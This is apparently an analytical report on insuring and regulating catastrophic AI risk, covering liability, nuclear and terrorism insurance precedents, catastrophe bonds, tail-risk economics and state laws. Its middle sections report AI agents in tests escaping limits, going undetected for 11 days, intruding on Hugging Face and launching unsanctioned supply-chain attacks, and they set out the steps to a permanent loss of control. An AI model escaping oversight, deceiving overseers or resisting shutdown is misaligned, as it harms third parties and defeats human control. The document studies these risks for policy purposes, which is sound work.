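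A loss at Stix and colleagues' $1.4 billion threshold would be almost five times the $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly has. The insurance industry as a whole could pay it, and could perhaps pay for their $30 billion scenario. Setting the premium would be harder, because nobody has a record of such events. Computer models of hurricanes can partly replace a record, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies test for this, but training may only have taught the systems to do well on the tests. Cotra, who was also one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion, thinks it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even over months, whereas an insurance policy usually lasts a year.

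Insurance could not cover a permanent loss of control, even if most people survived. Insurers decide how much money to set aside for a claim by estimating its final cost, and a harm that nobody can stop has no final cost. Trout and colleagues list loss of control among the risks that need purpose-built institutions, potentially including a government backstop, in which the state promises to pay losses that private insurers cannot. That promise is useful only while the government can still raise and distribute money.

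### Why nobody can insure against extinction

Private insurers lack the capital to cover a severe pandemic, but they couldn't insure against human extinction however much capital they had, because nobody would be left to collect. An insurer could promise to pay $1 trillion if humanity died out and hold no reserves, but no customer would pay for the policy. Its price would be zero whether the yearly chance of extinction was one in a million or one in ten, so it couldn't indicate that a model was dangerous. The insurer would also have no financial reason to demand precautions.

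Liability also fails to deter developers from risking extinction. Suppose a developer can release one of two models. The first has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 million of damage, so the developer would pay $1 million in damages on average. The second carries no risk of that damage but has a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction. The developer would pay nothing for extinction, since no court or claimant would remain. A developer that considered only its legal costs would therefore release the second model.

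Real developers have other reasons for caution, since their staff, shareholders and customers would die too. But the people who own and run a company are a tiny fraction of those whose lives would be at risk, so self-preservation gives them far less incentive than the total harm would justify. Courts could add to that incentive only by acting beforehand, for instance by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases, as the Institute for Law & AI proposes.

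Extinction is uninsurable even if we put a price on it, and any such price is largely arbitrary. Stix and colleagues set the top of their scale at about $550 trillion. Multiplying Cutler and Summers's $7 million per life by 8 billion people gives $56,000 trillion, about a hundred times as much. Even at the lower figure, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year means an average loss of $550 million a year. A government could use that number to decide how much to spend on prevention, but no insurer could charge it as a premium.

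The probability of losing control of AI is even more disputed than the price. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports one forecast from inside the industry. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such estimates as speculative. Insurance claims records could never settle the question, because human extinction would leave no one to file a claim.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

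In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

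The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing. METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI would accelerate its own development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

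Insurers can rely on AI's limited capability only while it lasts, and the tasks that AI agents can complete are growing longer every few months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. A newer model can also behave worse than its predecessors. In September AISI found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. METR's conclusion therefore supports the sceptics' view of the models of July 2026 much more than their view of later ones.

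### From near miss to catastrophe

On the sceptical reading, the events of July were small losses that existing institutions handled. Hugging Face knows who caused its loss and could claim the cost from a wealthy defendant. The agents were in unusual tests with safeguards switched off, and OpenAI maintains that the controls on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. AISI has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Publicity also brought a response, and Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety.

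Their opponents see early cases of a kind of harm with no upper limit. Nobody at OpenAI or AISI told an agent to attack outsiders, and AISI concluded that deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task. The most capable models also run first in testing, often without the safeguards that customers get. The cause of an incident matters too, because a company can permanently correct a configuration error, while a tendency in the model may reappear in another setting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a criticism that Anthropic told Congress its incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked that back.

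A contained breach would become a permanent loss of control only if an agent escaped its limits, avoided detection, kept running without its developer's computers and resisted every attempt to shut it down. OpenAI's agents escaped, and the company did not detect them for 11 days. Their activity fell as the test runs ended, so they did not keep running independently. The intrusion is therefore strong evidence about the early steps but provides almost none about the later ones.

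Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the two steps remaining after a breach has a 1 percent chance of succeeding. If the steps are independent, one breach in 10,000 leads to a permanent loss of control. But a more capable model may be better at both steps, so their success may be correlated, like insurance claims that stem from the same fault. If an agent that manages one step always manages the other, one breach in 100 leads to a permanent loss of control. Over 1,000 breaches, the chance of at least one permanent loss would be about 10 percent if the steps are independent and almost 100 percent if they always succeed together.

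The public record isn't enough to distinguish between these cases. METR's 44 incidents, Anthropic's four, the Hugging Face intrusion and AISI's tests make about 50, and none led to a permanent loss of control. If the chance of such a loss were the same in each incident, 50 incidents without one would rule out only a chance above about 6 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. The true chance could still be one in 100, one in 10,000 or zero. The incidents also differ greatly in seriousness, and newer models may change the odds.

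Stix and colleagues expect, on theoretical grounds, that competition will push companies and governments to give AI systems more access and more important work, until a single malfunction could cause loss of control. Even a perfectly aligned system could malfunction, so they consider it highly likely that society will eventually face such a threat. But they offer no probabilities, and their conclusion depends on people continuing to extend access after serious incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to become more cautious, as they did with other dangerous technologies.

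Inferring safety from a series of contained breaches also has a weakness, because people can learn only from breaches that somebody detects, so the record overrepresents agents that were bad at hiding. The ransomware losses of 2020 were also a warning, and insurers recovered because they could raise prices and demand better security at renewal. After a permanent loss of control, they would have no later chance to correct the mistake.

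## Whether rules should follow the most frequent harms or the worst

A regulator with a limited budget has to decide whether to prepare mainly for faulty invoices and invented refund policies, or for a pandemic and a permanent loss of control. Sceptics point out that most AI harms are of the first kind. The word "most" can mean three things here:

- Most incidents: ordinary failures outnumber catastrophes.
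- Most realised damage: ordinary failures account for most of the money and lives lost so far.
- Most expected damage: ordinary failures account for most of the average yearly cost of everything that could happen, with each event weighted by its probability.

The sceptics' record of incidents supports the first two claims, since no AI catastrophe has happened. But the record is weak evidence about expected damage, which matters most to someone deciding what to prevent.

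### Ordinary losses against one catastrophe

Suppose, with invented figures, that ordinary AI failures cause 1,000 losses a year of $1 million each. A $1 trillion catastrophe with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 has the same expected cost, $1 billion a year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the ordinary losses are ten times the catastrophe's expected cost.

| Yearly chance of the catastrophe | Chance of ten years without it | Ordinary losses as a share of expected damage |
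|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 91% |

In all three cases, ten years of records would probably contain 10,000 ordinary losses and nothing else.

Real losses come in many sizes, and the Pareto distribution gives a more realistic picture. If its exponent α, also called the tail index, is above 1, the worst fraction *q* of events causes a share of total losses equal to

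*q*^(1 − 1/α).

| Tail index α | Share of losses from the worst 1% of events | Share from the worst 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 46% | 22% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.2% |

A regulator who ignored the worst 1 percent of events would still deal with 95 percent of the damage if the tail index were 3, but would miss almost half of it if the index were 1.2.

Estimating the tail index, α, takes a lot of data. The usual estimate from *n* large losses has a standard error of about α/√*n*. With 50 comparable large losses, which is more than anyone has for frontier AI, an estimate of 1.5 would mean the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.08 to 1.92, and the worst 1 percent of events could cause between 11 and 70 percent of the damage.

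### The argument that catastrophe is the defining case

People who want rules designed around catastrophe can argue as follows:

- A societal-scale catastrophe from AI is possible.
- Its expected cost is greater than that of all ordinary AI harms together.
- Liability, insurance and safety plans do not reach it by themselves.
- Governments should therefore build the rules for AI developers around it.

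Few sceptics deny the first premise. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, call the risk speculative rather than impossible. The third premise has good support, because insurers exclude pandemics and no court could award damages after human extinction. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that market forces already reinforce liability for small risks and defective products, since customers can go elsewhere. Extra regulation is therefore more useful where the victims are third parties and the loss is enormous.

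The second premise is the hardest to establish, because it depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Even if it is true, the conclusion also requires that the proposed rules reduce the risk at an acceptable cost. In the invented example, a rule that halves a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a $1 trillion loss saves an average of $500 million a year. A rule that halves the ordinary losses saves the same amount, so the cheaper rule is better. If the rules don't interfere with each other, a government can adopt both.

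### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists had a similar dispute over climate change. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argues that standard cost-benefit analysis can break down when the worst outcomes have no known limit.

If the probability of exceeding a given level of harm falls no faster than that level rises, expected harm grows without limit as larger harms are included. This happens with a Pareto distribution whose tail index is 1 or less.

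Weitzman gave two reasons to expect this. Past experience contains little information about events far outside it, so an analyst has to assign extreme events a heavy-tailed probability distribution. A given loss also hurts people more the poorer they are, and in the standard equations this effect grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together, these assumptions imply that the expected benefit of setting aside a little more for the worst case is infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

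An analyst can get a finite answer only by deciding how much society would pay to avoid the end of civilisation, and the answer depends heavily on that choice. In one of Weitzman's examples, a 0.5 percent chance of a life-ending catastrophe would justify giving up about 83 percent of consumption to avoid it. He concluded that anyone who leaves extreme outcomes out of a climate policy analysis should have to explain why those outcomes don't matter.

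Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible disasters besides climate change, but he thought none of them nearly as critical. He judged them by how well existing knowledge limits the worst case. Astronomers know asteroids' orbits and how often they have hit Earth, so they can put the chance of a large impact very low. By that test, frontier AI in 2026 looks more like climate change than asteroids, because neither theory nor experience sets a firm upper limit on the damage.

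### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepted the mathematics of Weitzman's theorem but doubted that it applied to many real problems. He gave the example of a town deciding how far from a fault line people may build. Planners might start with earthquakes that have at least a 1 percent chance of happening each year, then add rarer ones. If the safe distance soon stops changing, the extremes hardly matter. If it settles only slowly, they matter a great deal, but the town can still choose a distance. Weitzman's theorem describes the case where the distance never settles.

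He also objected that the theorem's assumptions lead to absurd choices. They would require humanity to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of a collision. In practice, societies accept tiny risks of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive.

Nordhaus then looked for a tail heavy enough to produce the infinite result. He examined output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. About 11 percent of his observations came from periods in which output fell by at least 15 percent, and output fell by more than half in 1.1 percent of observations. His estimates of the tail index ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5, depending on the data and on how severe a fall he counted. At an index of 3, the infinite result holds only if people are more averse to risk than economists normally observe. He concluded that nobody had yet found a case that meets the conditions for the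 infinite result.

These data are weaker evidence about AI than about recessions. They cover national disasters during which other countries could still trade and send aid, and they include no global collapse. Nordhaus himself thought extreme events deserved careful attention, and his examples included "robotic enslavement".

His most useful point for AI rules is that if a policy can't stop the very worst outcomes, those outcomes shouldn't affect the choice of policy, however much they dominate the expected loss. A reporting requirement, for example, has to be justified by the disasters it could help prevent.

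The two economists ended up closer in their views than their exchange suggests. In a later paper, Weitzman called the theorem a "warning flag" whose relevance depends on the evidence in each case. Corey Dethier argues that they disagreed more about which possibilities should count in political decisions than about evidence or theory. Much of the dispute over AI also seems to be about which possibilities should count.

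### Whether governments should use the probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against relying on forecasts of extinction. They point to the lack of both a record of similar events and a tested theory like the physics that lets astronomers extrapolate from small asteroids to large ones, so forecasters must rely on judgment.

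AI experts and forecasters differ widely on how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median expert forecaster gave 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero. Participants discussed their forecasts for months, with prizes for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

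A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimates of very rare events can be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 percent. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Under a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably that the first forecaster was better.

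They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a guess is not such a reason. They compare the reasoning behind drastic restrictions to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether it exists. They want governments to choose policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

This is a good objection to banning a model on the basis of a survey's 10 percent figure. It is a weaker objection to using probabilities at all. A government that rejects a rule as too expensive is also relying on an estimate of the risk, because a high enough risk would justify the expense. One reader commented on the essay that policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk turns out to be high.

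*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes reporting what experts don't know alongside what they think. For example, if you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might put the chance of rolling a star at one in three. But depending on the three unseen sides, the chance could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. Lohn calls the lower figure belief and the higher one plausibility, and uses the gap between them to measure ignorance.

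Two experts can give the same probability of catastrophe for different reasons. One who says 25 percent may have strong evidence that catastrophe is unlikely but far from negligible, while another may have almost no evidence either way. For AI catastrophe, belief is probably low and plausibility high, so sceptics and their opponents can both truthfully say that there is little evidence for the other side's view.

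Lohn cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a group of worried experts put it at 25 percent, a 250-fold difference. A difference this large doesn't always change the best policy. Suppose one legislator puts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 250,000. A rule that cuts the chance by a tenth is worth $100 million a year to the first and $400,000 to the second. Both should support the rule if it costs $300,000 a year, but only the first should support it if it costs $50 million. The disputed probability therefore matters most for expensive measures, such as stopping the development of new models.

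### Kolt's black swans

The law review article *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) argues that policymakers have devoted considerable resources to well-documented harms such as biased algorithms, and far fewer to threats to infrastructure or democratic institutions. A black swan is an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt proposes that officials give more weight to the worst outcomes when they compare the costs and benefits of AI rules, which offers a way to act without knowing how probable those outcomes are.

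The idea draws on the maximin principle, which recommends the policy whose worst possible result is least bad. Kolt follows the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who considers the principle generally unsuitable for public policy but useful when officials can't assign probabilities. In the invented example, maximin would favour spending $10 billion every year to rule out the $1 trillion catastrophe, however unlikely it was. If the catastrophe had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, that spending would prevent an average of only $1 billion in losses a year.

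Maximin also gives little guidance when every option has a terrible worst case. Strict limits on AI might prevent an engineered pandemic, but they might also delay a vaccine for a natural one. Kolt recognises that neither action nor inaction is automatically safe, and recommends testing different rules. For instance, a government could pay people to find dangerous flaws in AI systems, then plant some flaws to see whether anyone reports them.

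Many of the black swans Kolt describes would unfold gradually rather than as a single disaster. He worries that systems used by millions of people could distort political debate or change a society's values. Laws that define catastrophe as a sudden event exclude such harms.

### How the laws define catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, has a precise definition. According to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

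- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The incident must also be one of the listed kinds, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; and a model evading its developer's control. The definition leaves out risks from information already public. An earlier draft, which a California Assembly committee analysed, required more than 100 victims.

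Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and that it separately defines large developers as those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

New York's RAISE Act began with a higher casualty threshold. The version enacted in December 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final version aligns some key definitions with California's. It also adopts California's $500 million revenue threshold and cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million,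 according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines systemic risk by a model's reach and by serious effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society that can spread widely. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so the definition can cover harms that build up across many users, including some that worry Kolt. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

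| Law | Threshold for harm | Threshold for training the model |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | More than 10^26 operations |
| New York, RAISE Act as enacted in December 2025 | At least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages | 10^26 operations |
| European Union, AI Act | No fixed number | Systemic risk presumed above 10^25 operations |

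The American thresholds are far below a societal-scale catastrophe. A loss of $1 billion is a fiftieth of the $50 billion line, and insurers routinely pay for larger hurricanes. Fifty deaths, at the $7 million per life that Cutler and Summers used, amount to $350 million, slightly more than the cover OpenAI reportedly has. So although these laws use the word "catastrophic", they also cover disasters that sceptics could accept as ordinary and insurable.

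They still leave out many serious harms because of the single-incident rule. Suppose a model helped criminals commit 2,000 separate frauds of $1 million each. The total would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. The deaths at issue in the chatbot lawsuits are also separate events, and a harmful conversation is not clearly one of the listed kinds of incident.

Reporting duties extend somewhat further. Under New York's Act, a developer must report a loss of control that causes even one death or injury, according to the definitions in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Regulators can therefore learn from some near misses before anyone is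 hurt.

### Whether today's victims lose out

Some critics object that planning for catastrophe takes attention from people whom AI is already harming. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument about the focus on extinction and adds that governments should dismiss long-range forecasts made with little confidence. The law's definition of catastrophe requires more than 50 victims, a threshold that a family suing over a chatbot could fairly question.

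One reply is that a single law doesn't have to cover every harm. California and New York both addressed catastrophe without dropping everyday harms. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and proposals concern problems such as bias and discrimination, and that New York's Act is unusual in focusing on catastrophe. California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). New York also passed separate rules on chatbots and synthetic media that year, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

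The number of laws doesn't show how well they protect people. Legislators and regulators still have limited time, but New York charges large developers for the cost of overseeing them, so its work on catastrophic risk need not use funds meant for consumer protection.

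## Whether liability, insurance and safety plans can be extended to catastrophes

Reporting duties may give a regulator warning of a catastrophe, but liability and insurance are meant to pay for the damage. The prospect of paying is also supposed to make developers careful. Compensation and deterrence both weaken once the damage exceeds what the developer owns.

### Developers that cannot pay

A developer with $2 billion in assets might have a 1 percent chance of causing $20 billion of damage. The expected harm is $200 million, but the developer can lose only the $2 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $20 million. A $50 million precaution that removed the danger would be well worth it for society, but a developer that considered only its own money would not pay for it.

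Trout examined which AI companies could pay a $20 billion liability. That is roughly the most cover any company can assemble from private insurers. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, since each has net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to classify, because their ability to pay would depend largely on whether investors gave them more money after a disaster. Trout used financial figures from mid-2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $2 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic are both much larger now, so a $20 billion award is less likely to bankrupt them.

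A company that can pay for the harm it causes may still be careless. Trout was surprised to conclude that inability to pay damages is not the main reason to expect too little care from AI developers. They are racing for market share, and rivals can copy safety research without paying for it. One company's accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, which tempts each company to leave the precautions to others. Young companies also tend to be overconfident. If this is right, even a company as rich as Alphabet might need more than the threat of a lawsuit to make it careful enough.

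### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 after a series of lawsuits over harm to teenagers, but it is not a clear example of a judgment-proof developer. According to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), the company had agreed earlier in the year to settle five cases, including the best-known one, Megan Garcia's. Google joined that settlement, and Fortune (2026) reports that the terms are secret and that the court filings contain no admission of liability. Other claims may remain. Gibbs Mura, a law firm that represents such families and is looking for more clients, says the settlements did not end the other lawsuits.

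Character.AI's running costs would have threatened it even without the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports figures from the chief executive's court declaration, which the news site 404 Media obtained. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The company also blamed "potential litigation related liabilities" and its dealings with regulators.

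Anyone with an open claim will now share limited money with the other creditors. Character.AI reported assets of $50 million to $100 million, and five more death claims at $10 million each would use up at least half of that. Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license some of Character.AI's intellectual property, and Character.AI planned to seek a buyer by the end of the year.

The case shows that ordinary claims could exhaust a small developer's money long before any catastrophe, but it is poor evidence that limited assets made the company careless. The families who settled had also sued Google, which is much richer, and victims of another start-up might not have a second defendant like that.

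### How nuclear insurance is layered

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover commercial nuclear power on their own. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divided the cost of an accident into layers. Trout and colleagues put these at about $500 million from private insurers today, then about $13 billion from the nuclear industry collectively, followed by government funds.

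In a $20 billion nuclear accident, the insurers would pay the first $500 million. Only after that was used up would the operators of all the country's reactors owe up to $13 billion between them, including operators that had nothing to do with the accident. Divided equally among about a hundred reactors, that is $130 million each, so every operator has a financial interest in the safety of the others. The remaining $6.5 billion, about a third of the total, would not be covered by either layer.

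The last layer is less certain than an insurance policy, because the Act caps the operators' liability at the first two layers and commits Congress to consider what further compensation is needed, without fixing a sum. The private layers would also cover only a small part of a much worse accident. They total less than 6 percent of the $235 billion that Belarus says it lost because of Chernobyl.

Trout and colleagues say the system made insurers confident enough to cover nuclear power and utilities confident enough to build plants, and that it has earned the government modest net revenue. But the country has never had an accident large enough to reach the third layer, so nobody knows whether Congress would pay promptly.

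### Terrorism insurance after 2001

The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, according to Trout, and insurers responded by restricting or withdrawing terrorism cover. Many bank loans required borrowers to have that cover, so major construction projects stopped and commercial aviation was disrupted. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 to get insurers to offer the cover again.

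Under the terms Congress set in 2019, which run through 2027, each insurer first pays losses equal to 20 percent of its relevant premiums from the previous year. The government then pays 80 percent of the rest, up to a combined limit of $100 billion a year. If the insurers affected by a $20 billion attack had collected $40 billion in premiums, they would pay the first $8 billion and a fifth of the remaining $12 billion, for a total of $10.4 billion. The government would pay $9.6 billion and could recover some of it later through a surcharge on policyholders.

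The government charges nothing in advance for this promise. Trout and colleagues therefore call the programme a straight subsidy, and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. It would also be of little use in many AI disasters, because the Treasury secretary has to certify an event as terrorism. That can include a cyberattack, but not a loss of control that nobody intended.

### Making AI developers insure one another

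Trout proposes requiring the few frontier developers to insure against a short list of catastrophic risks. Each developer would need a policy limit of at least about $2 billion. The insurer would have to cover harms that it would normally exclude, such as biological attacks or the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use a captive, which is an insurer they own, because it would not be independent enough to challenge them.

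Ordinary insurers would probably not sell such a policy. Those that Trout consulted might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, whereas cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent. Trout expects the market to fail above about $500 million. The mandate is meant to create a new insurer, preferably a mutual, which is owned by its customers. Nuclear operators already have one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, pay for safety research that all of them could use, and return any surplus. If the developers failed to create one, the government could force existing insurers to cover them jointly, at a higher price.

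A mutual with five members would be a very small pool. If each member had an independent 1 percent yearly chance of a $2 billion claim, the mutual would expect claims of $100 million a year, but in about 95 years out of 100 it would pay nothing. It would still need $2 billion available for the first claim. The members might then have to refill the fund just as investors were abandoning AI companies. Trout concedes that pooling does not work well for such risks. The main argument for the mandate is that an insurer with $2 billion at stake would study the danger and insist on precautions.

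### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Schwarcz and Wolff studied cyber insurance and found that insurers had done little to improve their customers' security. They expect AI insurers to be no better at rewarding developers for reducing risk. Trout accepts some of the evidence, including cyber insurers' long reliance on crude indicators of risk. After an attack, some insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the victim, in case the findings became evidence of negligence.

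Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously, and most require a few basic controls. Even a crude premium rises as a company deploys its product more widely, so it can discourage reckless expansion even if it doesn't reward careful design. Trout also notes that American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack. That is good evidence that they charged enough, but it is little evidence that they improved security, because an insurer can profit from careless customers if their premiums are high enough.

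Other industries provide better support for the mandate. American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, although machinery and working practices were also changing. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected one serious incident in about 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government report estimated one in 20,000 years, and the insurers' estimate was much closer to the actual rate.

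These nuclear insurers specialised in one industry. Trout notes that even sceptics of regulation by insurers accept that specialists can reduce losses effectively. Schwarcz and Wolff's finding is therefore a strong objection to a broad mandate under which general insurers compete to sell small policies, but a weaker one to a dedicated mutual.

A mutual could still have a reason to keep safety standards low. Courts consider industry standards in negligence cases, so an insurer that covers the whole industry might save money by making the worst members meet the existing standard while opposing a higher one. Trout favours strict liability for catastrophes, under which the developer pays whether or not it was careless, because the insurer could then save money only by preventing harm.

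The nuclear precedent is also weaker for AI because an insurer can inspect every reactor but not every use of a model. There are also few developers to share the cost. Raising $13 billion from five of them would cost each one $2.6 billion, twenty times what each reactor would owe.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply money that insurers lack. In AI Frontiers, Daniel Reti, who runs a company that measures AI risk, and the law professor Gabriel Weil propose catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If an AI disaster specified in the bond occurred, the money would go towards the damage and the investors would lose it. Since the whole sum would be set aside beforehand, the payment wouldn't depend on whether the developer stays in business.

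Reti and Weil assume an average loss of 2 percent of the fund each year and a further return of four to six times that amount, because investors demand more for a risk that is new and hard to model. The developer would then pay

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

of the fund each year. If five developers each paid $10 million, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. If each had its own bond, that would be only $70 million to $100 million per developer. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. The 2 percent figure is their own estimate, and no loss record exists to check it against.

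How a catastrophe bond defines a disaster matters as much as its price. The bond could pay after a court awards damages, which would be accurate but slow. It could pay faster if the trigger were a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, but someone would have to choose an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe. It could also pay when losses across the industry passed a threshold, which would avoid arguments about which developer was responsible but weaken each developer's incentive to be careful.

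To strengthen that incentive, Reti and Weil would tie each developer's payments to an independent safety index. They also argue that if investors refused to buy the bonds at a plausible price, it would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors could equally refuse because they did not understand the trigger, or did not want an asset likely to lose value at the same time as their technology shares. Trout and colleagues add that someone still has to assess the risk before selling the bond, and that such bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover.

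### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil has a separate proposal for losses that nobody could pay. Courts would add punitive damages when a developer caused a smaller harm that could have become a catastrophe. Let *a* be the yearly chance of such a near miss, *b* the yearly chance of the catastrophe, and *H* the cost of the catastrophe. An award of

*b* × *H* / *a*

for each near miss would make the developer's expected payments equal the expected harm. If *a* is 10 percent, *b* is 1 in 10,000 and *H* is $1 trillion, the award is $1 billion. The developer then pays $100 million a year on average, which is also the average yearly cost of the catastrophe.

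This would deter a developer while it could still pay, but a court would need to estimate *b*, which is the probability experts dispute most. A judge who put it at 1 in 1,000 would award $10 billion for the same near miss. The proposal also works only if the precautions that prevent near misses also prevent catastrophes. Otherwise, a developer might eliminate the minor breaches that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger.

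Heavy penalties could also discourage disclosure. OpenAI might have been less forthcoming about the Hugging Face intrusion if it had faced a $1 billion award. Weil's proposal would therefore need to be combined with mandatory reporting. The proposal also conflicts with attempts to make AI liability easier to insure, which Trout and colleagues observe that limiting punitive damages would do.

### A federal backstop

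CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a government backstop for catastrophic AI losses. In its key judgments, CSIS calls for a backstop modelled on the terrorism insurance programme, but in its detailed recommendation it prefers the Price-Anderson model, in which federal money comes after the industry's own. The Price-Anderson model is better for safety, because developers and insurers would lose a great deal before the government paid anything.

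A $20 billion AI loss shows how much would be left after each of the private arrangements, before counting the developer's own assets:

| Private money available | Amount | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| One developer's catastrophe bond at the initial size | $70–100 million | About $19.9 billion |
| A policy at the minimum limit Trout suggests | $2 billion | $18 billion |
| Private layers as large as those for nuclear power | $13.5 billion | $6.5 billion |

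CSIS describes a scheme for AI with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars, which would be enough for this loss. It credits the idea to Trout and colleagues, who call the proportions in their own diagram illustrative. They also discuss making the rest of the industry liable for whatever a bankrupt developer cannot pay, which would give developers a reason to police one another.

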